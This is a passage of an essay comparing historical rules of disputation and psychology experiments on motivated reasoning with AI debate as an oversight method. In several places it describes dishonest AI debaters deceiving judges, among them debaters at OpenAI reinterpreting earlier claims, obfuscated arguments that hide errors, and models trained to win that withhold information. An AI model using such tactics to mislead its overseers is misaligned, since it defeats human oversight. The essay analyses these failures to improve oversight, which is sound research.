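Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian whom the Church later made a saint, began as a probabiliorist, defended probabilism in works of 1749 and 1755, and around 1762 adopted a compromise called equiprobabilism. Under this rule, a person may follow the less safe opinion if the two opinions are about equally probable, but not if the safer one is clearly more probable.

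In close cases, equiprobabilists also hold that a person is free if it is uncertain whether a law exists, but still bound if it is uncertain whether an existing law has ended. For instance, someone who isn't sure he ever made a vow need not keep it, but someone who knows he made one and isn't sure he has fulfilled it must fulfill it.

This did not end probabilism, which most theologians accepted in the nineteenth century. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, its moderate form differs little in practice from equiprobabilism when the doubt is about whether a law exists. Moderate probabilists required "solid" support, enough to persuade many prudent people, and an opinion that is clearly weaker than its rival will often fail that test. If the standard is strict enough, asking whether a view is defensible is close to asking whether it is at least nearly as good as its rival. But the Encyclopedia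 adds that a single theologian of exceptional authority, such as Liguori, can still make an opinion solidly probable.

### Was the method at fault?

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defend the casuists in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They argue that reasoning from particular cases is a powerful way to handle moral problems and that the trouble came from abusing it. Schuessler credits their book with reviving casuistry in modern applied ethics.

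Some of the casuists' work supports them. There is a real difference between a lender who gives up a trading profit and one who gives up nothing. Theologians also asked what made an insurance premium fair, and in 1646 Pedro de Oñate concluded that the premium should double when the risk doubles. He reached this modern idea of expected value by thinking about cases of justice.

It is hard to say how often the casuists were wrong, because the papal lists of condemned views are not a reliable guide to their errors. For example, most economists today would accept that a lender may charge extra because money now is worth more than the same money later, but Innocent XI condemned this view.

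Still, much of what Pascal and the popes objected to depended on both ingenious arguers and a lenient rule. Vasquez could have redefined superfluity under any rule, but under a stricter one a rich man would have had to consider whether the redefinition was better than the plain reading. *Christian Moral Principles*, a modern work of Catholic theology, likens the laxest rule to letting a child go from one authority to another until somebody absent-mindedly says yes.

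### Defensible, or better?

The choice of rule matters more as arguers get better. Suppose a judge scores the case for each answer out of ten and calls a case defensible if it gets at least six. Extra skill adds two points to each side's score.

| Debaters | Case for the true answer | Case for the false answer | Which answers are defensible | Which case is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 5 | the true one | the true one |
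| Highly skilled | 9 | 7 | both | the true one |

The case for the true answer stays ahead by the same margin throughout. A judge who picks the better case is right both times, but one who checks only whether a case is defensible starts to accept false answers. Comparing the cases doesn't protect the judge if extra skill helps the false side more, or if the judge has a blind spot that a reply can't fix.

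When two opposing opinions both qualify as probable, something other than the arguments has to decide between them. Pascal's penitent chose by convenience. One of the propositions that Alexander VII condemned in 1665 allowed a judge to take money for choosing between litigants whose opinions were equally probable. Innocent XI condemned the view that it is probably permissible for a judge to rule according to the less probable opinion. So the Church tolerated Medina's rule for people deciding about their own conduct but would not extend it to a judge deciding between two parties.

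In AI oversight, a judge who only asks whether one adviser's answer is acceptable sets a minimum standard, and training will teach the adviser to meet it. An opponent who defends another answer lets the judge compare the two, but one will always win, even when both cases are poor. The scholastics dealt with this partly by requiring the safer opinion where a mistake could gravely harm body or soul. A developer who uses debate to decide whether software is safe to run could similarly require the case for safety to win by a wide margin.

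## Rules of disputation in Greece, India, Islam and the Latin schools

Casuists mostly argued in print, where a reader could take time over a doubtful step. A disputant arguing face to face can also win because the opponent is slow, flustered or confused by an ambiguous word. Scholars in Greece, India, the Islamic world and Latin Europe all held formal disputations, and in each place some tried to separate arguing for the truth from arguing to win.

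### Refutations that only look like refutations

Plato's *Euthydemus* portrays two elderly brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, who teach verbal combat for a fee. Socrates says they "can refute any proposition whether true or false" and that they promise to teach the skill to anyone in a short time.

The brothers demonstrate on a boy named Cleinias. Euthydemus asks whether the wise or the ignorant learn, and Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that the boy will lose whichever he says. Cleinias answers that the wise do. Euthydemus points out that pupils don't yet know what they are learning, so they must be ignorant. Dionysodorus then asks which pupils learn what a schoolmaster dictates, and Cleinias has to say that the wise ones do. Socrates later explains to him that the Greek verb for "learn" can also mean "understand", and that the brothers had switched between the two meanings.

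If two such experts debated each other, the side defending the truth would have no advantage (an *a* of 1 in the contest formula), and a judge would pick the right side no more often than by tossing a coin.

Later, Euthydemus argues that Socrates knows everything, because he knows some things and the same man can't be both knowing and not knowing. Socrates replies that he lacks knowledge only of the things he doesn't know. Euthydemus dislikes such qualifications and wants plain answers. But the true answer needs the qualification, so a rule that made Socrates answer yes or no would have helped Euthydemus's trick.

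Aristotle studied such tricks in *Sophistical Refutations*. He distinguishes contentious arguments from teaching, from reasoning based on common opinions, and from examining what somebody claims to know. He calls an argument sophistical if it only looks valid, or if it is valid but only appears to bear on the subject. For example, someone might deny that a walk after dinner is healthy by citing Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. A doctor could learn nothing from that argument, even if Zeno was right.

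Aristotle traces apparent refutations to thirteen sources. Six depend on language, such as ambiguous words, and the others include assuming what one has to prove. He also says a questioner can make an opponent easier to beat by hurrying him, making him angry, or talking at length, because people can't keep many things in view at once. He remarks that finding the flaw in an argument at leisure is different from answering it quickly under questioning. Written AI debates give the judge more time, but a long argument is still hard to keep in view.

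Aristotle says that demanding a yes or no answer is the job of an examiner, whose target is "the ignorant pretender". A contradiction shows that at least one of the pretender's answers is false, but not which one. A judge who always rules against the side caught in a contradiction will therefore reject some true answers because their defenders gave bad reasons for them.

### Tricks in defence of the truth

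The Nyāya Sūtra, the founding text of an Indian school of logic, distinguishes three kinds of debate:

- *Vāda* is a friendly discussion between people who want to find out what is true.
- *Jalpa* is a contest in which each side defends a thesis and tries to win.
- *Vitaṇḍā* is a contest in which one side attacks without defending a thesis of its own.

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained practises something like *vitaṇḍā*.

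In *Futile and false rejoinders*, Prets (2001) explains that the two contests add quibbles, rejoinders and points of defeat to the methods of friendly debate. A quibble (*chala*) deliberately misinterprets the opponent's words. In an example from an ancient medical treatise, one physician calls another *navatantra*, meaning that he has newly learnt his texts. *Nava* can mean "nine" as well as "new", so the other replies that he has only one textbook, not nine.

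A rejoinder (*jāti*) often answers an argument with another of the same pattern. For example, someone argues that sound is impermanent because it is produced, like a pot, and an opponent replies that sound is permanent because it has no body, like space. A listener who judges only by the pattern will find the two arguments equally good. To tell them apart, she has to ask whether everything produced perishes and whether everything without a body lasts. The second claim is doubtful, since a feeling of pleasure has no body and soon passes. Prets asks whether the early texts regard rejoinders as mere tricks. The question is fair, because such a reply can also expose an argument that rests on likeness alone.

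A debater can lose on any of twenty-two grounds, called points of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*). These include changing his thesis, repeating himself, falling silent and failing to notice that his opponent has already lost.

The Nyāya school of logic kept a place for contests as a way to protect the truth. The Nyāya Sūtra compares them to the "thorns or branches" that people put around seedlings. Modern scholars disagree about how much this allows. Prets (2003), in *Parley reason and rejoinder*, writes that the aim of these contests is victory, even by tricky means. Sudo (2021) holds that the Nyāya philosophers did not mean to let debaters cheat one another. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse* translates a passage that falls between these views, allowing even a dispassionate person to use such devices occasionally to reassure honest people whom fraudulent critics have frightened.

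Making an exception for tricks used in defence of the truth has some merit. If only the dishonest side uses tricks, it gains an advantage in skill that may outweigh the other side's advantage of being right. But most debaters believe they are defending the truth, so in practice the exception covers everybody. A judge who sees both sides quibbling can't tell which is doing so for the sake of the truth.

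The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti rejected unfair means of debate in the *Vādanyāya*, a work on the rules of debate. Sudo explains that he recognised only friendly discussion among good people, for one another's benefit. Older Buddhists had accepted unfair means, but according to *Siddhi Vinischay Tika Part 01*, Dharmakīrti denounced such means as inconsistent with Buddhist morality. The Jain philosopher Akalaṅka and most later Jain writers agreed with him, though one, Yaśovijaya, allowed unfair means in exceptional cases.

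According to *Indian Logic Part 03*, Dharmakīrti also objected to the long list of points of defeat. He held that a debater who offers a faulty reason has lost, and that logic already explains what makes a reason faulty, so a separate list adds nothing. The Nyāya philosopher Jayanta replied that the twenty-two points were only illustrations. *Indian Logic Part 03* mostly sides with Dharmakīrti. If the list is only illustrative, a judge still needs some principle for deciding about a move that isn't on it.

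Dharmakīrti's rules also allow a debate to end without a winner. If a proof has a fault and the opponent can't point it out properly, neither side wins, because neither has recognised the truth. This rule is attractive as a way to handle obfuscated arguments in AI debate, because a dishonest debater who hid an error well would get only a draw, and the developer could then reward neither side.

But somebody has to know that the proof was faulty. If the opponent missed the fault, the judge has to see it herself to tell the proof from a sound one that survived every objection, and a judge who can do that hardly needs the opponent. She could declare a draw whenever she was unsure, but then a dishonest debater who couldn't win could still keep the honest side from winning by confusing the argument.

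### A disputant against disputation

The Persian theologian Al-Ghazzali attacked disputation in *The Book of Knowledge* after a successful career in it. He had come to the court of Nizam al-Mulk, the vizier of the Seljuk empire, around 1085. According to *Al-Ghazali*, an account of his life, he stood out for his skill in the debates there, and the vizier gave him a chair at the Nizamiyya academy. He later left the post and wrote *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, which opens with *The Book of Knowledge*.

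Al-Ghazzali blames the popularity of disputation on patronage. The first caliphs knew the law themselves, but later ones needed jurists, so ambitious men studied law to get posts. When princes began to enjoy theological debates, scholars took up theology. Those debates led to bloodshed, and the fashion shifted to debating points on which two schools of law disagreed. If rulers had favoured some other authority or science, he writes, scholars would have followed them and still claimed to be serving God.

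He doesn't condemn all debate. Searching for the truth together is part of religion, but under eight conditions. Two of these concern priorities, since nobody should debate while neglecting his own duties or more urgent needs. Al-Ghazzali complains that almost nowhere is there a Muslim physician whose word the law accepts, yet no jurist takes up medicine. The remaining six concern how people debate:

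- The debater must be free to adopt whichever view proves right, even against his own school.
- He should discuss cases that have arisen or probably will.
- He should debate in private, because an audience makes people defend themselves whether they are right or wrong.
- He should be like someone searching for a lost object, who is grateful to whoever finds it.
- He should let his opponent drop one argument for another, and he should not hide what he knows.
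- He should choose opponents he can learn from, and not inferiors he can confuse.

An AI debater in a zero-sum game with an assigned answer breaks several of these conditions by design. The duty not to hide knowledge may be the most relevant. Al-Ghazzali describes a typical exchange in which a debater names the reason behind a legal ruling and a critic asks for proof. The debater says it is the best reason he has found and invites the critic to produce a better one. The critic replies that he knows of others but that the rules don't oblige him to state them. Al-Ghazzali says the critic is lying if he knows of no other reason, and sins by concealment if he does. The audience can't tell which, and a judge has the same difficulty when an AI debater says that an argument has a flaw the debater can't locate.

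Al-Ghazzali says debate breeds ten vices, most of them faults of character such as envy and rancour. In his account, debaters pry into an opponent's early life, and even look for blemishes on his body, to embarrass him. They quote only his weak points. They hate to see the truth come from him, and they deny it so often that contradiction becomes a habit and they dispute even the Qur'an.

He also considers the argument that debate is useful because nobody would study without rivalry. He grants that this is partly true, just as boys would dislike school without the prospect of ball games. An ambitious scholar may even save others while ruining himself, like a candle that gives light as it burns up. *The Book of Knowledge* is therefore stronger evidence about what contests do to the people in them than about how often the audience ends up with the wrong answer, which is what a developer would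 mostly want to know.

### The master's answer

In medieval Latin universities, a respondent defended an answer, opponents raised objections, and a master presided. The master later gave a determination, in which he stated his own answer, gave his reasons and replied to the opposing arguments. From around 1230, masters at Paris also held sessions before Christmas and Easter at which the audience could ask about anything.

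A judge's mistakes are easier to find when he has to reply to the losing arguments. If a master overlooked the best objection, his reply would contain no answer to it. But a master usually knew more than the disputants, who were often his students, while the judge in an AI debate knows less than the debaters. If a dishonest debater has fooled her, she may give its reasons as her own.

The schools also had an exercise called *obligatio*, in which the respondent accepted a starting statement, usually a false one, and had to answer questions as if it were true. His opponent tried to force him into a contradiction. Suppose the respondent is in Paris and the statement is that he is in Rome. He says no when asked whether the river outside is the Seine, and when asked whether the people in front of him live in Paris, he says that they must be travelling. A good respondent could keep this up for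 a long time, so consistency alone doesn't separate true claims from false ones, and the questioner needs some fact that the respondent can't deny.

John of Salisbury came to the schools of Paris in 1136, before the universities took shape, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John of Salisbury*. In his *Metalogicon* he describes his twelve years of education and a later visit to the companions he had left disputing on the hill of Sainte-Geneviève. He says they had lost their sense of moderation but had otherwise not changed. They were still disputing the old questions and had not added one small proposition towards answering them.

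John of Salisbury concluded that dialectic, the art of reasoning through disputation, is bloodless and sterile on its own. One chapter of his *The Metalogicon* is titled "That dialectic is ineffective when it is divorced from other studies". De Wulf points out in *History of Medieval Philosophy* that John still valued dialectic as training and defended it against theologians who wanted to ban it from the schools.

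One question the schools debated was whether general terms such as "human" stand for something real beyond individual humans. De Wulf quotes John's complaint that the world had grown old over it and had spent longer on it than the Caesars took to conquer and govern the world. Philosophers still disagree about it, and no observation seems able to settle it. The companions' lack of progress may therefore be due more to their subject than to the way they argued.

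### Debate in Tibetan monasteries

Tibetan monks still practise formal debate. Under the old timetable at Sera, one of the great monasteries of the Geluk school, monks debated for about eight hours a day during debate sessions. Georges Dreyfus, who was a monk for many years and the first Westerner to earn the highest Geluk degree, describes the practice from experience in *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping* (2003).

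A standing questioner puts statements to a seated defender in the form "It follows that this is so, because of that." The defender has three permitted answers:

- "I accept" means that he agrees with the statement.
- "The reason is not established" means that the reason is false, as in "It follows that all dogs are intelligent because they are primates."
- "There is no pervasion" means that the conclusion doesn't follow, as in "It follows that all dogs are primates because they are mammals."

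The respondent may object to a question that is ambiguous or loaded, such as "Did you bring back the computer you stole?" Otherwise he must quickly choose one of the three answers. If he starts explaining what he means, the questioner may mock him as a great teacher about to give a sermon.

One of Dreyfus's examples is about impermanence. Buddhists define the impermanent as the momentary and hold that all things are momentary. The defender says that "momentary" refers to a brief moment.

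1. The questioner says that things therefore last only a short moment, since they are momentary. The defender accepts.
2. The questioner points to a mountain that has stood for millions of years and asks whether the defender has ever seen anything older than a moment.
3. The defender gives way and agrees that some things are older than a moment. The questioner gets him to agree that the mountain therefore lasts longer than a moment.
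4. The questioner repeats the opening statement. The defender can no longer accept it. If he says that the reason is not established, he denies that things are momentary, which is a basic Buddhist doctrine. If he says that there is no pervasion, he contradicts his own account of the word.

If the defender chooses the last answer, the questioner announces that the root thesis is finished. The win shows that the defender's statements were inconsistent, but it leaves open whether the mountain is momentary. The position he abandoned in step 3 was a classical Buddhist one, and he could have kept it only by saying things that sounded absurd.

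Dreyfus writes that debaters prefer to win by contradiction because it is hard to tell a blatant absurdity from a valid point that merely seems odd. A judge who knows less than the debaters will find this even harder, and many true answers in science and mathematics seem odd at first.

Tibetan debates have no formal judge. Listeners can recognise a direct contradiction without special skill, but when none occurs they often disagree about who did better. They are also not neutral. In formal debates the crowd joins in the questioner's shouts, and a clever insult can stick to a monk for life. Tibetan scholars have also disagreed about when a debater deserves to lose. *Who Deserves to Be Punished During a Formal Debate* (Jamtsho, 2026) compares two scholars who both built on Dharmakīrti but came to different methods for deciding this.

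Dreyfus reports that monastic scholars disagree about whether they debate to find the truth or to train their minds. Some use debate to absorb the great texts and are happy to see a debater settle a point with a quotation, while others think of it as inquiry and regard a quotation as a sign of weakness. Debate does allow some inquiry. A debater who says "my teacher said so" is in effect admitting that he can't think for himself, and a defender may deny a basic doctrine for the sake of argument. But he knows that the doctrine will still be accepted the next day, and until recently monks passed their examinations however badly they argued.

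Nemoto (2013) explains in *Who is a Proper Opponent?* that, in Tibetan theory, a proper opponent is someone seeking the truth, not a debater who sets out to refute the other side. In practice, debate is more competitive, and the questioner hides where his questions are leading until he is ready to trap his opponent. Over twelve years, Dreyfus saw some monks try to wound or humiliate others, but found this rare. Teachers told students to be open to being shown wrong. They could also notice and correct someone who debated out of spite, which is harder with a model that learns from millions of unobserved debates.

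### Which rules survive more skill

Bans on particular tricks are probably the weakest protection. They work only when the judge recognises the trick, and a good debater can disguise it or find a new one. The popes had this problem when they condemned lax opinions one at a time. A ban is more useful when a machine can enforce it, as with the tool Khan and colleagues used to mark quotations that matched the story.

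A rule that holds debaters to their earlier answers goes further, because each new lie must fit the old ones. But it conflicts with Al-Ghazzali's condition that people should be free to drop an argument. He thought that returning to the truth itself refuted the error, and that nobody should reject it for contradicting what the speaker said before. That is right when both people want the truth, but the dishonest debaters at OpenAI abused that freedom by reinterpreting what they had said. The Tibetan rules would have stopped this, but they would also have penalised an honest debater who noticed his own mistake. A middle way is to let debaters withdraw a claim openly, tell the judge, and hold them to everything that rested on it.

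The duty to reveal what one knows would help most if anyone could enforce it. Al-Ghazzali relied on fear of God for this. Developers can prompt a model to disclose relevant information, but a model trained to win may omit it. A judge could punish concealment, but that works only if concealment is discovered fairly often.

A rule limiting which questions may be debated doesn't depend on the debaters' honesty. Al-Ghazzali wanted disputants to argue about real cases, partly because showy hypothetical ones attracted crowds. Real cases also sometimes have consequences that people can observe. A developer could likewise limit AI debate to questions where some of the answers can later be checked, such as whether a program crashes, but this would exclude many of the questions for which debate would be most useful.

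### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly all the critics of disputation were insiders, including those who attacked pilpul and probabilism. They knew the practice well, but they also had rivals in it. Plato competed with the sophists for students and wrote both sides of the argument in the *Euthydemus*. Dharmakīrti argued against a competing school. John of Salisbury wrote the *Metalogicon* during a quarrel over what the schools should teach. Their testimony counts for more when it goes against their interests, as when Al-Ghazzali condemns the skill that made him famous.

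Victories are no easier to assess, because the winning side often kept the record. Tibetan tradition holds that the Indian master Kamalaśīla defeated a Chinese monk at the end of the eighth century and so established the Indian form of Buddhism in Tibet. Dreyfus notes that a later story, in which the scholar Khedrup defeats his rival Rongtön, comes from Khedrup's own school.

Bad disputations are also more likely to leave a written record than good ones. Suppose that 5,000 out of 100,000 disputations misled the audience, and that someone wrote about one in ten of these but only one in a thousand of the other 95,000. The record would then contain about 500 bad disputations and 95 good ones, so about 84% of the recorded disputations would be bad, compared with 5% of all disputations. Nobody knows the real rates of reporting, so the number of complaints is very weak evidence of how often disputation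 failed.

The catalogues of tricks are better evidence. Aristotle and the Nyāya philosophers both listed wordplay, probably independently. People don't usually make rules against tricks that never work, so this suggests that ambiguity was fooling opponents or audiences in both places. The Tibetan and Latin material adds less support, because Tibetan scholars learned from Dharmakīrti and Latin ones from Aristotle.

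The sources almost never contain an independent check on who was right. A master's determination doesn't provide one, and neither do the shouts of spectators in a debating courtyard. To measure whether being right helps a debater win, someone has to know the correct answers and count how often the side defending them wins. The disputants argued mostly about law, theology and metaphysics, where only other disputants could have said who was right.

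## Experiments on skilled reasoners and bias

Psychologists can provide the independent check that the records of disputation lack, by setting a problem whose answer they know or by giving people the same evidence with the labels swapped. They have used both methods to test whether better reasoners are less partisan or only better at defending their side.

### Intelligence and myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to find and accept arguments for one's own side more readily than arguments against it. In *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence* (1991), Perkins, Farady and Bushey asked people of various ages and levels of education about public questions, such as whether more money for schools would improve teaching. Each person gave an opinion and then listed reasons on both sides. People with higher IQs listed more reasons for their own opinion, but not more reasons against it.

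When the researchers pressed people for reasons on the other side, they came up with many more. So they could think of objections, but they seem to have lacked the motive to look for them that an opponent in a debate has.

In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak review experiments in which people judged evidence, and conclude that the size of myside bias has little to do with intelligence. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. When the car was German, 78% wanted to ban it from American roads, but when it was a Ford, only 51% thought Germany should ban it from its roads. The gap was about as large among students with high scores on the SAT, a college entrance test.

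So intelligence helps people find more arguments for their side, but it doesn't make them weigh the evidence more fairly. If a developer replaces a judge with a more intelligent one, the new judge should be able to follow harder arguments but won't necessarily be less partisan.

Knowledge of a subject may even increase bias. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge gave about 260 students at Stony Brook University arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and told them to be even-handed. The students rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and thought of more objections to them. When they could choose what to read, they mostly chose sources on their own side. The bias was strongest in students who knew a lot about politics or began with strong opinions, and these students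 tended to end up with more extreme views.

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026, *Cognition*) found that people's ratings of everyday arguments depended more on what they already believed about the claim than on how good the argument was.

Some of this is reasonable, since someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false should suspect a hidden flaw in an argument for it. But such suspicion helps least when the truth is surprising, which is when a judge has most to gain from a debate. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a wrong answer, and the honest debater has several independent arguments that should each multiply the odds of the right answer by four. After two of them, a fair judge will be 64% confident in the right answer. If the judge discounts unwelcome arguments so that each only doubles the odds, the judge will need four to reach the same confidence.

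Training in argument doesn't seem to stop people from being swayed by how a question is put, either. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with other academics on two kinds of moral puzzle. One was the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, for instance by diverting a runaway trolley or pushing a man in front of it. The other was a choice between rescue programmes, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths.

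The order of the cases and the choice of words affected the philosophers as much as the other academics. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues. This suggests that a developer can't remove framing effects just by hiring expert judges. But the participants were answering a questionnaire, and nobody pointed out to them that the two descriptions were equivalent, so the experiment doesn't show that philosophers would resist such a correction.

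### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that skill makes partisanship worse is an experiment on numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it showed. In one version, the study tested a cream for skin rashes:

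| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column. A smaller share of cream users got better, so the right answer is that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts with a table like this. They notice that far more cream users got better than got worse (223 against 75), or that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107). Both wrongly suggest that the cream works.

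Other participants saw the same four numbers in a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, with columns for falling and rising crime. For each topic, Kahan and colleagues gave half the participants a table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. This let them compare how liberals and conservatives read identical numbers when the correct answer suited their politics and when it didn't.

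Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate participants did better whatever their politics, and about three quarters of the most numerate tenth were right. When the data were about a gun ban, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right, and their politics affected their answers. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more likely people were to read the gun-ban table correctly if it supported their political side than if it went against it. The gap was 45 percentage points among people who had answered seven of nine numeracy questions correctly, and 25 points among those who had answered three correctly.

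Kahan and colleagues attribute this to differences in when people bother to calculate. A conservative who glances at the table and thinks it shows that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to look again, and if he is numerate, he will find the mistake. If the table seems at first to show that bans increase crime, he has no reason to check. Numeracy therefore helped people mainly when the right answer was welcome. The researchers suggest that checking selectively is sensible for each individual, because one person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on policy, but disagreeing with friends can damage those friendships.

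In a debate, this behaviour would be a bigger problem in the judge than in the debaters. If two numerate partisans argue about the table, one of them will always dislike the answer the shortcut gives and so have a reason to calculate the percentages. AI debaters have the same incentive. A partisan judge who likes the shortcut's answer has no reason to look further, so the debate can correct the error only if the judge is willing to accept the calculation when the other side presents it.

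### Does numeracy make partisans worse?

The original estimate of the difference between the two gaps was imprecise. It was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could easily have been small. Kahan and colleagues circulated the paper in 2013, and other researchers soon tried to repeat the result.

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people favoured their own side, but they did not find that more numerate people did so more strongly. A guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The researchers who first reported the effect also argued that failures to replicate it might come from small samples that didn't represent typical Americans.

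Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment after registering their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that gives the desired answer. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the results of this replication and two other studies as mixed. They also count six failed replications and one successful one, which was done in Australia.

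Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a test to answer the complaint about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original authors agreed it was representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers in a study of gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the pattern was the reverse of the original result. The less numerate half were about 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, and the more numerate half only about 2 points, though the difference between the halves could have been chance. Only the result on taxation resembled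 the original, and that could have been chance too.

Party loyalty seems to contribute to the partisan gap even after accounting for what people already believe about a policy. Stagnaro and colleagues had asked for these beliefs beforehand. People were about 6 points more accurate when the answer agreed with their beliefs, and political identity had a separate effect of about 8 points.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, got a different result in an online sample of 1,000 American adults. More numerate participants showed no extra bias when grouped by political identity, but they did when grouped by their prior attitude to gun control. Research on other topics is also divided. Hutmacher and colleagues (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, cite studies in which numeracy increased the bias, left it unchanged or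 reduced it.

The partisan bias is well established, but the claim that numeracy makes it worse is not. The most representative test found no such effect. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the earlier replications. Numeracy helps people solve the problem, but may not affect how far they favour their own side. This fits what Stanovich, West and Toplak found for intelligence.

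### Making the evidence easier to read

If people are biased because they skip the calculation, doing it for them should reduce the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants answered first without help and then with it. Text explaining how to calculate the answer reduced the bias only slightly. In a second experiment, adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

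Yu and Opfer replaced the table with lines of equal length, one for each group of cities, and shaded the share where crime fell in green and the share where it rose in red. People who saw the lines were right 75% more often than people who saw the table. The lines helped equally with skin cream and gun control, whether or not people welcomed the answer, so they seem to have made the problem easier in general rather than removing political bias in particular.

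Simplifying the numbers may not be enough to remove bias. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker, Patel and colleagues that included easy tables, with, for example, 20 against 10 in one row and 15 against 15 in the other. People solved these tables more often, but their bias shrank only slightly. They still had to realise that they should compare proportions.

An honest debater can take that step for the judge by saying that 75% of the cream's users got better, compared with 84% of the others. A dishonest opponent could reply, also correctly, that 68% of the people who got better had used the cream. The honest debater would then have to point out that 78% of the people who got worse had used it too. None of these experiments included such an opponent. They show that judges can set aside an unwelcome shortcut when they are given the right comparison, but not that they will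 recognise a misleading comparison when somebody offers them one.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved for social use. On their account, people reason to justify themselves, to persuade others and to judge the reasons others give them. If reasoning did not evolve mainly to help individuals find the truth, that may explain why people so consistently neglect objections to their own views.

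On this theory, it makes sense to produce arguments lazily. A speaker doesn't know which objection a listener will raise, so it takes less effort to offer the first plausible reason and improve it if the listener isn't satisfied. Listeners need to be more careful because they can be misled, but they miss useful information if they reject good arguments. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and careless when they produce reasons, and more demanding but fairly accurate when they evaluate other people's.

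Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved some short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people and decided whether to change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and reason as someone else's, and falsely told the participant that they had given a different answer.

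Some participants noticed that the argument presented as someone else's was their own. Among those who didn't, more than half rejected it (56% in one experiment and 58% in another). They were more likely to reject it if it was wrong, so they were not simply hostile to anything from a stranger. The result covers only these participants, who may have thought least about their original reasons. It still shows that people can often find a flaw in an argument that they let through when they made it themselves.

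AI safety researchers have criticised the theory because it affects how far a judge can be trusted. In the post on debate discussed earlier, Ngo summarised it as the claim that reasoning evolved to win arguments rather than to find things out. Yudkowsky called this obviously false.

Yudkowsky objects that people must be able to respond to a kind of argument before anyone can benefit from using it. Suppose everybody is moved only by appeals to authority, until someone is born who can also be moved by evidence about how often things happen. This won't help him win arguments, because nobody else responds to such evidence. It may even hurt him, because he will misjudge what convinces other people. The ability can spread only if it is useful in some other way, for example by giving him truer beliefs. Yudkowsky adds that if arguments served only to move people, there would be no reason for persuasive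 ones to be useful in building a spaceship.

Ngo agreed that reasoning isn't arbitrary and edited the post. On the clarified view, reasoning developed through a contest between speakers, who tried to convince listeners, and listeners, who tried to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. This is closer to what Mercier and Sperber claim. It answers most of Yudkowsky's objection, because it gives listeners a reason to care about the truth, but it doesn't explain how the first listeners came to recognise good arguments.

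Ngo finds the theory encouraging for AI debate. If evolution rewarded people for overconfidence in their own claims, and human reasoning can still support science, then debate might lead to the truth even when the training incentives aren't quite right. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other objection, about a much harder search for persuasive sentences.

### When truth wins in groups

If people judge other people's arguments better than their own, groups should solve problems that most of their members can't. The classic test uses a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

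Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule doesn't say that consonants need odd numbers.

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave this task to 143 university students. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups. If each member of a group of five or six has a 9% chance of solving it alone, the chance that at least one will is about 38% to 43%, and a majority almost never would. So the groups must have done more than adopt the answer of a member who already knew it, and some probably worked it out by criticising one another's choices.

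Psychologists describe this pattern as "truth wins", meaning that one member with the right answer can convince the rest. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out when it should happen:

- The group shares a system for deciding what counts as correct, such as arithmetic.
- It has enough information to solve the problem.
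- Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when they see it.
- A member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate it.

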